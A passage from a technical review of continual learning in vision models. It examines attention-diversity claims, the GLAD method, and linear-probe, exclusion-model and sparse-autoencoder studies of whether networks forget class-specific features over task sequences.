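Yoon and colleagues passed images from the held-out task, T9, through ViT backbones saved after T0 and after T8. In the supervised and SimSiam models, attention became more local in the low layers and broader in the deep ones, where most heads also had high entropy. In the SimMIM model, almost every layer kept a mix of local and broad heads, and the heads became more varied and more local as training continued.

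They interpret local attention as a sign of general low-level features such as edges and textures, and broad attention in deep layers as a sign that the network has adapted to its training classes. On this account, masked models transfer best because their attention stays local and varied throughout, and the other models improve because their low layers become more general.

The supervised model does not fit this account well. Its deep layers moved in the direction that Yoon and colleagues call undesirable for transfer, yet its fine-tuning accuracy on T9 rose. Perhaps the low layers matter more. But if more local attention in one layer counts as the reason for better transfer, and broader attention in another does not count against the account, almost any change in attention would fit it.

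The results with Swin-T are a little less straightforward. Yoon and colleagues report that attention distance generally fell during the sequence, more slowly for supervised training than for SimMIM. Swin-T's windows are only seven by seven tokens, so its heads cannot attend as broadly as a ViT's. All of these results are plotted without printed values, and no runs were repeated to show how much the patterns vary by chance.

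The difference between objectives is well established, but it does not depend on sequential training. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022), the source of Yoon and colleagues' distance measure, found much the same patterns after ordinary pre-training. Its supervised and contrastive models attended locally in low layers and broadly in deep ones, while SimMIM had both kinds of head in every layer. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also found long-range attention in the later layers of contrastive models, with heads and patches increasingly alike. For a one-layer transformer on simplified images, *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves that masked training learns different attention for different parts of the image,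 whereas contrastive training makes nearly all patches attend to the dominant part.

The barely trained networks in the continual-learning study may simply have been moving towards the attention pattern that their objective always produces. Longer training on T0 alone might have had the same effect, which the study could easily have checked by measuring attention in a network trained that way.

### Freezing the lowest or deepest layers

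Yoon and colleagues come closest to an intervention in their layer-freezing test, where fixing the two lowest or two deepest layers after T0 reduced the supervised model's fine-tuning gain but hardly affected the MAE's. They suggest that a masked model can learn varied attention in any layer, so the others make up for the frozen ones. Their plots fit this explanation. When they froze part of a SimMIM model, distance and entropy fell faster in the unfrozen layers, and they saw no comparable shift under supervised training. But the accuracy results come from the MAE, not SimMIM. The result for the deepest layers also has a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning has to readjust a masked model's last layers anyway, so it may not matter much whether they stopped changing after T0.

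The supervised result does not seem to generalize either. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained a ViT-B on 200 successive tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. Freezing the first 11 of its 12 blocks gave higher accuracy on the tasks than training the whole network. They argue that conflicting tasks damage the early layers if those layers keep changing. Yoon and colleagues used only nine tasks, and their network was poorly trained after T0, so its early layers probably still had more to gain than to lose from further training.

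Sun and colleagues also found that the feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, deteriorated the most. Within attention, the values were less stable than the queries and keys. Attention distance and entropy depend only on queries and keys, so they can miss much of what changes in a continually trained transformer.

### GLAD step by step

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning adapts the whole backbone to one task, which may make it a worse starting point for the next. Yoon and colleagues designed GLAD (global attention discretization) to prevent this. The idea is to let a small added component, the adaptor, handle what is particular to the current task, while a penalty keeps the backbone's attention varied. For each new task, the method works as follows:

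1. Start from the backbone left by the previous task. Add a new classifier, and add an adaptor to each attention module. The adaptor's diagonal entries all start at 1, presumably so that it changes nothing at first.
2. Compute the usual classification loss on a batch of labelled images, and the average attention entropy of every head.
3. Add a penalty based on those entropies, then update the backbone, the adaptors and the classifier together.
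4. Keep the backbone for the next task. Discard the classifier and the adaptors, or store them if the old task still matters.

In a network with L layers, the full loss is

classification loss + (1/L) Σₗ [ 1/(sₗ + ε) + λmₗ² ]

where sₗ is the standard deviation of the head entropies in layer l, mₗ is their mean, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the last term.

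Suppose a layer has four heads with entropies 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the first part of the penalty is about 10. If the entropies spread out to 0.7, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.3, the standard deviation rises to 0.3 and the first part falls to about 3.3. The mean is 1 in both cases, so the second part stays at λ. Because the first part is the inverse of the standard deviation, it affects layers whose heads have similar entropies most, and in supervised models these are the deep layers.

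Yoon and colleagues include the second part, which favours low entropy, to promote locality. But a low-entropy head need not be local, since a patch in the four-patch example can put all its weight on the opposite corner. A penalty on distance would have matched their argument better. Their pseudocode omits the second part, and their training settings list no value of λ for GLAD, so it is unclear whether the reported results used the second part.

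Yoon and colleagues use "global" and "local" in confusing ways. They describe masked models as strongly local when they analyse attention, but when they discuss linear probes they write that masked modelling "focuses on capturing global attention rather than the local one". In presenting GLAD, they equate "global" with features useful for every task and "local" with features adapted to one. The most charitable reading is that they use each word in two senses, one about the image and one about tasks. The method is coherent under that reading, but a reader who takes "global attention" to mean broad attention will think that GLAD preserves what it is meant to limit.

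They also suggest that re-attaching an old model's adaptors recovers that model at any time. That would work if the backbone stayed fixed, but GLAD updates the backbone on every task, so the old adaptors would be attached to a different network from the one they were trained with.

### What GLAD gained

Yoon and colleagues tested GLAD in their experiment with pre-training on T0 to T4 and fine-tuning with labels from T5 on. The table gives final fine-tuning accuracy on T9, in percent, followed by GLAD's advantage after each task, in points.

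| Pre-training | Without GLAD, after T8 | With GLAD, after T8 | Advantage after T5 | T6 | T7 | T8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.80 | 79.04 | +1.22 | +0.78 | +1.06 | +1.24 |
| SimMIM | 80.12 | 81.62 | −0.10 | +1.02 | +1.56 | +1.50 |
| MAE | 71.19 | 74.30 | −0.44 | +2.67 | +4.94 | +3.11 |

GLAD was ahead in ten of twelve comparisons, which is encouraging, but the four figures in each row come from one continuing run, so they are not independent. The results also have no error bars. In the main experiment, two equivalent supervised runs differed by 2.4 points, about twice GLAD's advantage for the supervised model, so that advantage could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the MAE result.

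For the masked models, GLAD had no advantage after one task and a clear one after three, as one would expect if the backbone gradually became a better starting point. For the supervised model, GLAD's advantage was about the same from the first task on, which looks more like a one-time benefit.

Even if the gains are real, attention diversity may not be the cause. GLAD adds trainable parameters, and an adaptor can absorb some of the change that a task would otherwise cause in the backbone. The penalty might also work as ordinary regularisation, by limiting how closely the network fits each task. Yoon and colleagues did not test the adaptors without the penalty or the penalty without the adaptors. Those two runs would have tested their explanation better than the comparison they published.

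### Does local or varied attention improve transfer?

Xie and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it does. Among SimMIM models trained with different mask sizes and proportions, those with the best fine-tuning accuracy tended to have shorter attention distances. This is only a correlation, since masking determines how hard the training task is and could affect both accuracy and attention distance. They also removed the last two to eight layers of a supervised model, where the attention heads had become nearly identical, and the model located human body joints more accurately. Masked models did not improve when layers were removed. The diversity explanation predicts this, but the layers removed from the supervised model were also the most specialised for ImageNet's classes, which could explain the improvement instead.

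Other papers interpret the same measures the opposite way. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) treats long attention distances in the last layers as a sign of better generalisation to new kinds of images. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) presents broader attention in early layers as an improvement over a baseline that it calls "overly local". *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) suggests that, in very small transformers, the low attention distance and entropy in an MAE's higher layers may hurt transfer to tasks with little data. Researchers can apparently interpret either pattern as favourable once they know which model performed better.

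Experiments that change attention directly are more useful. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* provides the best evidence that attention matters. Copying only an MAE's attention maps into a new network raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 85.1%, compared with 85.7% for fine-tuning all the weights. Copying the maps from the last 15 of 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit, so deep layers seem important.

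But the benefit depends on the model. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 pre-trained models from 11 families. For four families, including CLIP and DINOv2, transferring attention made the new network worse than training from scratch, unless the new network also had the original model's architectural components. The quality of the attention maps, measured by how well they located objects, did not explain which families failed. In a separate test on three models, starting from the pre-trained feed-forward weights alone always helped more than starting from the attention weights alone. For DINOv2, the feed-forward weights raised accuracy by 3.9 points, while the attention weights lowered it by 1.6.

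In two studies from 2026, performance did not depend on particular attention patterns. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small transformers on CIFAR-100 with different ways of altering the images. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced the attention distance of the most local head from 0.316 to 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the image's diagonal. AutoAugment, which changes shape and colour, reduced it to 0.254. Yet accuracy rose from 48.5% to 55.1% with CutMix and to 55.2% with AutoAugment. So large gains do not require local attention, at least on the training classes and with one run per setting.

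Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested diversity more directly, with a penalty that made different patches attend to different places. The more varied attention had no detectable effect on how well accuracy held up on sketches and other unusual images. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, about the size of GLAD's gains. It also measured robustness on familiar classes, not transfer to new ones. Ponnock did confirm part of the earlier account, finding that classification training made the attention of different patches more alike than it had been after masked pre-training.

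Attention entropy, which GLAD controls, was a poor general predictor of forgetting in Xia (2026), *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. Xia fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on satellite images and pet photographs, then measured how much accuracy it kept on CIFAR-100 without training on that dataset. Within one combination of dataset and training method, changes in entropy tracked the loss of accuracy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. But the direction varied between combinations, and over all 48 runs the correlation was only 0.36. In one comparison on the satellite images, two training methods raised entropy by almost the same amount, about 1%, but one model kept 41% of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy and the other 86%. Xia suggests that the direction depends on whether the evidence for a class is spread across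 the image, as in satellite photographs, or concentrated in one object. A direct measure of how similar the features remained to those of the original model was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.96.

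## How much of an old task the representation forgets

If later training destroys class-discriminative features, a linear probe on an old task should reveal the loss. Two groups ran this test on similar networks and reached opposite conclusions. Davari and colleagues (2022), who proposed the test in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, concluded that representations forget little. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, concluded that they forget nearly everything specific to a task. Their measurements largely agree, and the groups differ mostly over what to compare the final probe accuracy with.

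### Probe accuracy falls much less than output accuracy

Davari and colleagues mainly studied sequential training without any protection against forgetting. In their most realistic experiment, they trained a network on ImageNet and then on three much smaller datasets in turn: Scenes (67 indoor scene categories), CUB (200 bird species) and Flowers (102 flower categories). After each dataset, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, once with the original head and once with a new linear head.

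They plot the results of this sequence for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The numbers they print are for a larger convolutional network, VGG-16, which was trained on ImageNet and then on either CUB or Scenes. Before training on the second dataset, it classified 71.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The table gives its ImageNet accuracy afterwards, in percent, for plain training and for two methods that aim to reduce forgetting. LwF (learning without forgetting) records the old network's outputs on the new task's images and penalises the network for departing from them. EWC (elastic weight consolidation), like SI, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

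| | Old head, after CUB | New head, after CUB | Old head, after Scenes | New head, after Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 50.9 | 64.5 | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| LwF | 63.6 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| EWC, strong penalty | 60.3 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 68.5 |

Training on birds lowered the network's accuracy on the old task by 20.7 points with the old head but only about 7 with a new one. LwF's advantage over plain training was 12.7 points with the old head and 2.7 with a new one. LwF therefore prevents most of the loss measured with the old head, but the results with a new head suggest that the representation forgets little even without LwF.

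This was a mild test, though, because the three later datasets have between 2,040 and 6,033 images each, a tiny fraction of ImageNet's size. In the ResNet-18 version, the network trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs and stopped early on every later dataset, so it had little opportunity to overwrite what it had learned. The strong EWC penalty preserved ImageNet accuracy best but lowered accuracy on Scenes to 42.1%, compared with 56.9% for plain training.

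CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, is a harder test because every task is the same size. Right after training on the first task, the networks classified about 82% of its test images correctly (chance is 10%). The table gives their accuracy on that task after training on all ten. The replay networks keep training on a few stored images of every class.

| | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
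| Plain training | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| LwF | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Under plain training, accuracy fell 61 points with the old head and about 17 with a new one. Davari and colleagues conclude that in many well-known cases of catastrophic forgetting, the representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

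The 17-point loss described as minimal is larger than the 6.0-point fall on which Yoon and colleagues based their claim that class-discriminative features are lost. Results on CIFAR-100 also disagree. The supervised transformer of Yoon and colleagues lost nothing on its first task, but on the same kind of split, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) reports a fall from 61.6% to 46.8% with ResNet-18. The perfect retention in Yoon and colleagues therefore looks like the exception, though it is unclear whether the architecture explains it.

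### Supervised contrastive training and long sequences

Davari and colleagues also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a supervised contrastive loss (SupCon). It works like the contrastive loss described earlier, except that all images of the same class count as matches. Without needing a classification head, the network learns to give all cats in a batch similar feature vectors that differ from those of other classes.

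On CIFAR-100, SupCon ended with a probe accuracy of 70.4% on the first task, against 64.8% for cross-entropy. Probe accuracy dropped at first, then stayed level and even rose as the network learned later tasks. The same happened on MiniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with small images, split into 20 tasks. Probe accuracy declined towards the end with replay using 20 stored images per class, but not with SupCon.

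In a much longer sequence of 200 tasks, each with five ImageNet classes, plain cross-entropy training eventually caught up with LwF on the first task. SupCon, which stored no images, overtook replay that stored five images per class. SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels, started lower and then stayed roughly flat.

Five labelled images per class were enough to recover much of the first CIFAR-100 task. Davari and colleagues averaged the feature vectors of each class's five images and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. At the end of the sequence, the SupCon network reached 48.0% accuracy on the first task this way, close to the 52.1% that replay achieved with the same number of stored images.

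Either memory of the old task or a good general representation would produce that result. Five images per class might work almost as well for ten classes that the network had never trained on, but they did not test this. The SupCon curve rises, and later training cannot add to what a network remembers of its first task, so the rise must come from features learned on other tasks. Those features can also hide forgetting of the first task.

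In a variant where the network saw each CIFAR-100 image only once, it had 18.6% accuracy on the first task right after learning it. After all ten tasks, a linear probe reached 39.8% on that first task. Some of the gain comes from training the probe for longer than the original head, but the later tasks probably contributed too.

The same ambiguity affects their finding that wider networks forget less. Making ResNet-18 four times as wide raised the final probe accuracy on the first task from 64.8% to 70.5%, while accuracy with the old head hardly changed (20.8% and 21.2%). The wider network may have kept more of the first task or learned more from the other nine.

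### Measuring the loss against the gain

Hess and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 of them and held out the last. Each task had about 2,500 training images and lasted 50 epochs. They repeated the experiment with five random assignments of classes to tasks. The network chose only among the five classes of the task being tested, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

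Probe accuracy on the sixth task began to rise before the network had trained on that task at all. It jumped during the sixth task and then fell back almost to where it had been just before. Measured from the peak, the fall was modest. Measured against what the network had gained by training on the task, it was nearly total. To express this, they define relative forgetting:

relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy just before it)

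A value of 0 means the network kept the whole gain, and 1 means it lost all of it. The value exceeds 1 if accuracy ends up lower than it was before training on the task. The following percentages are invented.

| | Before the task | Right after | Later | Fall | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 70 | 86 | 72 | 14 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| Old head | 20 | 86 | 30 | 56 | 56/66 = 0.85 |

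The old head's accuracy falls four times as far as the probe's, but training on the task had also raised it about four times as much, so the share of the gain that is lost is about the same in both rows. Before that training, the head was at chance, whereas a probe on the backbone could already reach 70% accuracy with features from earlier tasks.

Hess and colleagues found roughly this on MiniImageNet. Except for the first few tasks, the network lost almost all of what it had gained on a task, and relative forgetting was at least as high when measured with a linear probe as with the old head. The trends were the same on CIFAR-100 and with nearest-neighbour classification instead of a probe.

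The first task was the clearest exception. Its relative forgetting levelled off after one or two further tasks when measured with a probe, while the loss with the old head kept growing. This matters for the other studies because forgetting is hardest to see on the first task, and the main results of Davari and colleagues and all the old-task results of Yoon and colleagues concern that task.

Relative forgetting is unstable when the network gains little from a task, because the denominator is small. A four-point gain followed by a four-point fall counts as complete forgetting, though with 500 test images per task either change could be partly noise. The ratio also doesn't measure how useful the network still is. In the invented example, the network scores 72% with a newly trained head and 30% without one. The absolute figures of Davari and colleagues are the right measure of that usefulness,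 but not of whether training on the task left anything behind.

Measuring retention without a baseline can understate forgetting. Trivedi and Melwani divide their final probe accuracy (46.8%) by the initial one (61.6%) and report that the network retained 76% of its knowledge of the first task, or forgot 24%. This assumes that a network that knows nothing about the task would score zero, but guessing would score 10%. With that baseline, relative forgetting is 29%. If a probe on an untrained network's features reached 30%, relative forgetting would be 47%. Trivedi and Melwani do not report that accuracy, so the true figure is unknown. They also count the success of a retrained head as separate evidence, but training a new head on a frozen backbone is the same test as a linear probe.

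### Leaving one task out

Even a suitable baseline does not show where the remaining accuracy comes from, so Hess and colleagues trained a second network, the exclusion model, on the same sequence with one task removed. They then probed both networks on the removed task. Because the exclusion model never trained on that task, any advantage of the ordinary network must come from having trained on it.

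The table gives this advantage in percentage points for each of the first nine tasks, measured right after the task and again at the end of the sequence.

| Task left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the task | 23.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| End of the sequence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

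On average, the advantage shrank from 15.4 points to 1.0, a loss of more than 90%. The standard errors of the final figures range from 0.4 to 1.5 points, which Hess and colleagues consider too large to tell whether any advantage remained. All nine final figures are positive, which suggests that some did, but the comparisons are not independent, because they share the same ordinary networks.

This is much better evidence for the loss of class-discriminative features than a falling probe curve. It also explains why the first task appears robust. When training starts from random weights, the network learns general things about photographs from the first task that it also learns from every later task. A network that has never seen the first task can reach the same probe accuracy on it as the one that remains after later training.

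The exclusion model cannot show whether the ordinary network kept the shared features throughout or lost and relearned them, because both lead to the same probe accuracy. For example, later training may have left an edge detector from the first task in place, or it may have overwritten that detector and produced another.

Task size probably also matters. Each task had only five classes, and the tasks after it supplied at least ten times as many similar photographs. A task with 100 classes, like those of Yoon and colleagues, might leave a longer-lasting advantage. They could have checked this by training another network on T1 to T8 and probing it on T0. Their ordinary supervised network ended at 33.7% on T0. If the network trained without T0 had reached the same accuracy, nothing specific to T0 would have survived in the ordinary one, and the measured fall of 6.0 points would understate the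 loss, because the later tasks had added shared features that also help on T0.

### When the loss stops, and in which layers

If later tasks keep renewing the shared features, the fall in probe accuracy should slow once the task-specific part is gone. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025) observed such a curve in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*. They trained small ResNets on 50 tasks, once with CIFAR-100 and once with low-resolution ImageNet images. Probe accuracy on the first task fell for about ten tasks and then stayed within a narrow range, and the network could still separate that task's classes to some extent.

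They also offer a theory. It measures how closely a linear transformation can map a network's current features back onto its old ones, judged by the worst-fitting image of the old task. In the earlier example in which training swapped two features, a linear transformation undoes the swap exactly, so this discrepancy is zero. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that is proportional to

(ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

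where ω is the distance that the features one layer earlier have moved, divided by their original size. The expression is 0 when ω is 0, reaches 1 when ω is 1, peaks at about 1.2 and then settles back towards 1. Under their assumption that the features move steadily further with every task, the bound therefore rises and then levels off. But a bound that levels off only limits how large the discrepancy can become, so the experiments are the stronger evidence that forgetting slows down.

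Kim and colleagues also found that forgetting was faster and more severe in deeper layers, and that wider networks took longer to reach the plateau. Other probe studies also found more forgetting in deeper layers. When Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet on two halves of CIFAR-10, one after the other, probe accuracy on the first half fell from 85.8% to 80.1% in the last block but rose by about a percentage point in the first two. In Trivedi and Melwani's CIFAR-100 network, probe accuracy rose by about two points in the two earliest groups of layers, and nearly all of the loss was in the last group.

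Later training, rather than better retention, may explain why early layers are stable in these results. Early layers tend to compute edges, colours and textures, which are needed for every set of photographs, so later tasks can maintain or improve these features. Hess and colleagues raise this possibility in their review of earlier work, but they ran their exclusion experiment only on the final features. Running it on each layer would show how much of the early layers' stability comes from the old task.

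Strong representation may protect a feature from being forgotten, as repetition does. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained small networks with replay on synthetic data, where they knew every underlying feature and each task normally used a separate set. Features faded fastest when the network represented them weakly and in directions that overlapped with those of many other features. Strongly represented features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped. Some task-specific features might survive in a real network for the same reason, but the exclusion results on MiniImageNet suggest that a linear probe can use very few of them, if any.

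### Training without labels, and memorised images

An experiment in the appendix of Hess and colleagues suggests that label-free models may still forget, even though their probe accuracy on T0 generally rose in Yoon and colleagues. Hess and colleagues repeated their tests with SupCon and with Barlow Twins, a label-free method that makes the features of two views of an image agree while keeping different features uncorrelated.

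Barlow Twins gained less from each task than supervised training did, but its features were more useful for other tasks. On the earliest tasks, probe accuracy eventually rose above its level right after training, much as it did for the label-free models of Yoon and colleagues. Yet the exclusion test on two tasks showed that training on them gave only a marginal advantage, which on average had almost disappeared by the end of the sequence. The network lost nearly all of the little task-specific knowledge it had gained, but its accuracy still improved because of what it learned from the other tasks.

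SupCon also forgot newly learned information quickly, which seems to contradict the favourable results of Davari and colleagues. The two findings could both hold if SupCon's accuracy on the first task stayed level or rose because of training on later tasks. The ranking of SupCon and cross-entropy also depends on the set-up. SupCon performed worse than cross-entropy when Hess and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs on the first task and 100 on each later one, but better when Davari and colleagues trained for 50 epochs per task on CIFAR-100. Hess and colleagues decline to call the forgetting of either method catastrophic, because neither has a trained head whose collapse they could compare it with.

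In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the supervised probe experiment on CIFAR-100 with five runs. Probe accuracy on the fifth task rose when the network trained on that task, then quickly fell to about its previous level, as Hess and colleagues had found.

Kozal and colleagues also studied what happens to images that a network has memorised. An image has a high memorisation score if networks usually classify it correctly when trained on it and usually misclassify it otherwise. Mislabelled and unusual images often score high. The researchers estimated the scores by training 250 networks on random halves of the data, then tracked the high-scoring images of the fifth task through the sequence. Even the images with the highest scores followed the same curve as ordinary test images.

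The replication is good evidence for the general curve, but weak evidence that the result extends from general class features to individual memorised images. A probe could classify many of these images even on features from before the fifth task, when the network had not yet seen them. Kozal and colleagues conclude that the scores, which they computed with all 100 classes present, do not identify what a network memorises during a sequence. Their other results support this, since the same ten classes needed less memorisation when the training set contained fewer classes. They also trained the new head on the fifth task's training images, which include the memorised ones, so the head could have learned some of them itself.

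### What forgetting costs on new tasks

Losing features might not matter for transfer if they were useful only for their own task. Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) came close to this view in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, concluding that forgetting and representation learning are largely independent. They trained networks on a sequence of tasks, then fine-tuned them on small samples from new tasks. Accuracy on the new tasks improved with every task the network had already learned, though more slowly than with joint training. Replay and a version of EWC greatly improved accuracy on old tasks but barely helped on new ones.

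One of their own experiments suggests otherwise. They created synthetic tasks that alternated between two sets of underlying features. The network's units moved closer to a set while it was in use, then away from it during the next task. The match stopped improving at a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Forgetting between appearances limited how well the network learned even recurring features.

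To measure this loss on photographs, Hess and colleagues built an ensemble baseline that forgets nothing by saving a copy of the backbone after each task. To test the held-out task, they ran every image through all the copies, joined the feature vectors end to end and trained one linear head on the result. The copies come from the same training as the ordinary network, so the ordinary network had also learned everything in the ensemble at some point. Joint training would be a less precise comparison, because it not only prevents forgetting but also lets a network contrast classes from different tasks.

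The ensemble and the ordinary network are identical after the first task. Over the rest of the sequence, probe accuracy on the held-out task improved by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the ordinary network. These percentages are relative to the accuracy after the first task, since they don't otherwise fit the total gains over an untrained network, which were 36.5 points for the ensemble and 24.9 for the ordinary network. Together, the figures imply a probe accuracy of about 45% for the untrained network, 64% after the first task, and, at the end of the sequence, 82% for the ensemble and 70% for the ordinary network.

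So the first task supplied about 19 of the ordinary network's 25 points, and the other 18 tasks added only about 6. When every copy was kept, those 18 tasks added almost 18 points. Training on the first task raised the network's probe accuracy by 23 points on that task's classes and by about 19 on classes it had never seen, so most of what it learned at that stage was general.

The comparison with the ensemble probably overstates how much accuracy is lost to forgetting. The ensemble has 19 times as many features as a single network, which makes classes easier to separate with a linear head. Hess and colleagues tested this by compressing the joined features to the size of one network's output. Accuracy fell slightly but stayed well above that of ordinary training. For Barlow Twins, it fell much more. Compression also doesn't remove the benefit of combining several imperfect networks, which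 usually helps even when none of them has forgotten anything. A fairer comparison would join 19 networks that had all trained on the same task. A single network of fixed size may also not have room for everything the copies contain, so the ensemble is more an upper limit than a realistic target.

### Methods that forget less do not always gain more

Hess and colleagues next tested whether ordinary methods against forgetting could capture some of the ensemble's advantage. Besides replay and LwF, they tried MAS (memory aware synapses), which penalises changes to weights that strongly affect the network's output, and PackNet, which freezes a separate subset of the weights for each task so that later tasks cannot change it. The table's middle column gives average probe accuracy on each task right after training on it, in percent. The last column gives the total gain on the held-out task over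 an untrained network, in points, with its standard error.

| | Accuracy on the current task | Gain on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.0 | 24.9 ± 2.3 |
| Ensemble | 86.4 | 36.5 ± 2.0 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 ± 1.8 |
| Replay, 50 images per class | 81.4 | 29.8 ± 1.4 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1 | 30.9 ± 1.5 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 ± 1.3 |
| LwF | 85.2 | 32.1 ± 1.9 |
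| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 ± 2.2 |

MAS and replay with 20 images per class both reduced relative forgetting but did not improve the held-out result. They also learned less from each task, which may have cancelled out the benefit of forgetting less. PackNet forgot nothing but gained the least. Hess and colleagues suggest that its separate weights produce unrelated representations, so one task contributes little to another.

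LwF did best among the single-network methods. It learned each task almost as well as plain training, retained some task-specific information in the exclusion test and closed about 60% of the gap to the ensemble. Larger replay memories also helped, but even with 100 images per class, a fifth of the training data, the exclusion model was almost as accurate on the sixth task by the end, so replay mainly improved features the tasks share.

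These results partly explain why Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from preventing forgetting. A small replay memory and a penalty on weight changes did not help here either, but other methods did. The results also fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that DER failed to protect T0 with a memory of far fewer than 20 images per class.

The claim that a continual learner loses class-discriminative features while accumulating transferable ones is better supported by the MiniImageNet experiments than by the study that made it, because the experiments show both changes with the same kind of test. Probe accuracy on the held-out task rose during the sequence, while the advantage from having trained on any particular task nearly vanished. The loss is therefore specific to old classes, and a general decline in linear separability cannot explain it. However, the ensemble results suggest that the loss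 limits the gain. A network that kept more would have transferred better, provided it still learned as much from each new task.

It is less certain how far this applies to the transformers of Yoon and colleagues, because Hess and colleagues used convolutional networks, small images and five-class tasks. They also measured transfer with a linear probe rather than by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can relearn lost features, so forgetting probably reduces transfer less when transfer is measured by fine-tuning.

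## Whether lost features are erased or only harder to read

A fall in linear-probe accuracy shows that a linear head can no longer separate the old classes as well, but it doesn't show what happened to the features. Later training may have erased the network's response to stripes, for example, or only moved it to a different combination of numbers in the feature vector. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by tracking individual visual patterns through a sequence of tasks. They conclude that much of what seems lost is still present and that a linear map can restore it.

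### Sparse autoencoders

Following single entries of the feature vector would not work, because networks tend to represent more patterns than the vector has entries. The patterns then overlap, and one entry may respond to fur, wheels and sky. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to pull the patterns apart. It turns the feature vector h into a longer vector z, then rebuilds h from z:

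z = g(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, while the function g sets most entries of z to zero. In Filus and colleagues' version, z has twice as many entries (called units) as h, and only about ten stay above zero for each image. Each unit has its own direction in feature space, so the autoencoder has to represent every image as a sum of about ten directions. This works best when each direction captures a pattern that recurs in many images.

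Many units seem to correspond to single concepts. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the images that most strongly activated one unit showed penguins, and those for another showed brown, furry objects. Other units responded to more than one concept, such as one that responded to both cats and cars on CIFAR-10. Filus and colleagues therefore call the units "concept proxies" and stress that they are not true semantic entities.

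They also checked that images activating the same unit resemble each other more than they would by chance. But they measured resemblance with the same backbone that supplied the autoencoder's training data, so a good score was almost guaranteed. The autoencoders explained more than 60% of the variation in the features, which could leave up to 40% untracked. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, add that autoencoders trained from different random starts can find different units.

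### Following one concept through later training

The method compares the features of the same images before and after later training:

1. After task t, train an autoencoder on the features hₜ of that task's training images.
2. Train the network on s more tasks, compute the new features hₜ₊ₛ of task t's images, and encode them with the old autoencoder.
3. Fit a linear map from new features to old ones by minimising the average of ‖Whₜ₊ₛ + b − hₜ‖² over task t's training images.
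4. Apply the map to the new features of test images and encode the result with the old autoencoder.

A unit counts as active if it exceeds its original average value on at least 5% of the images. The deletion ratio is the share of originally active units that are no longer active. For units that become inactive, Filus and colleagues also train a separate linear classifier to predict from the new features whether the unit originally responded to an image. They score the classifier with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

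A hypothetical unit for stripes has an activation above its average on 10% of images right after task t. The table gives invented figures for what might happen to it afterwards.

| Outcome | Images above average, new features | After the linear map | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 9% | not needed | not needed |
| Recovered | 1% | 8% | not needed |
| Decodable | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Lost | 1% | 2% | 0 |

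The fifth outcome, "seemingly deleted", covers the last three rows, in which the unit is inactive in the new features. A unit can be decodable without being recovered because the map has to fit all the old features at once, while the separate classifier only has to detect one pattern. The map tends to shrink old features it can only partly predict, so the unit may stay below its threshold.

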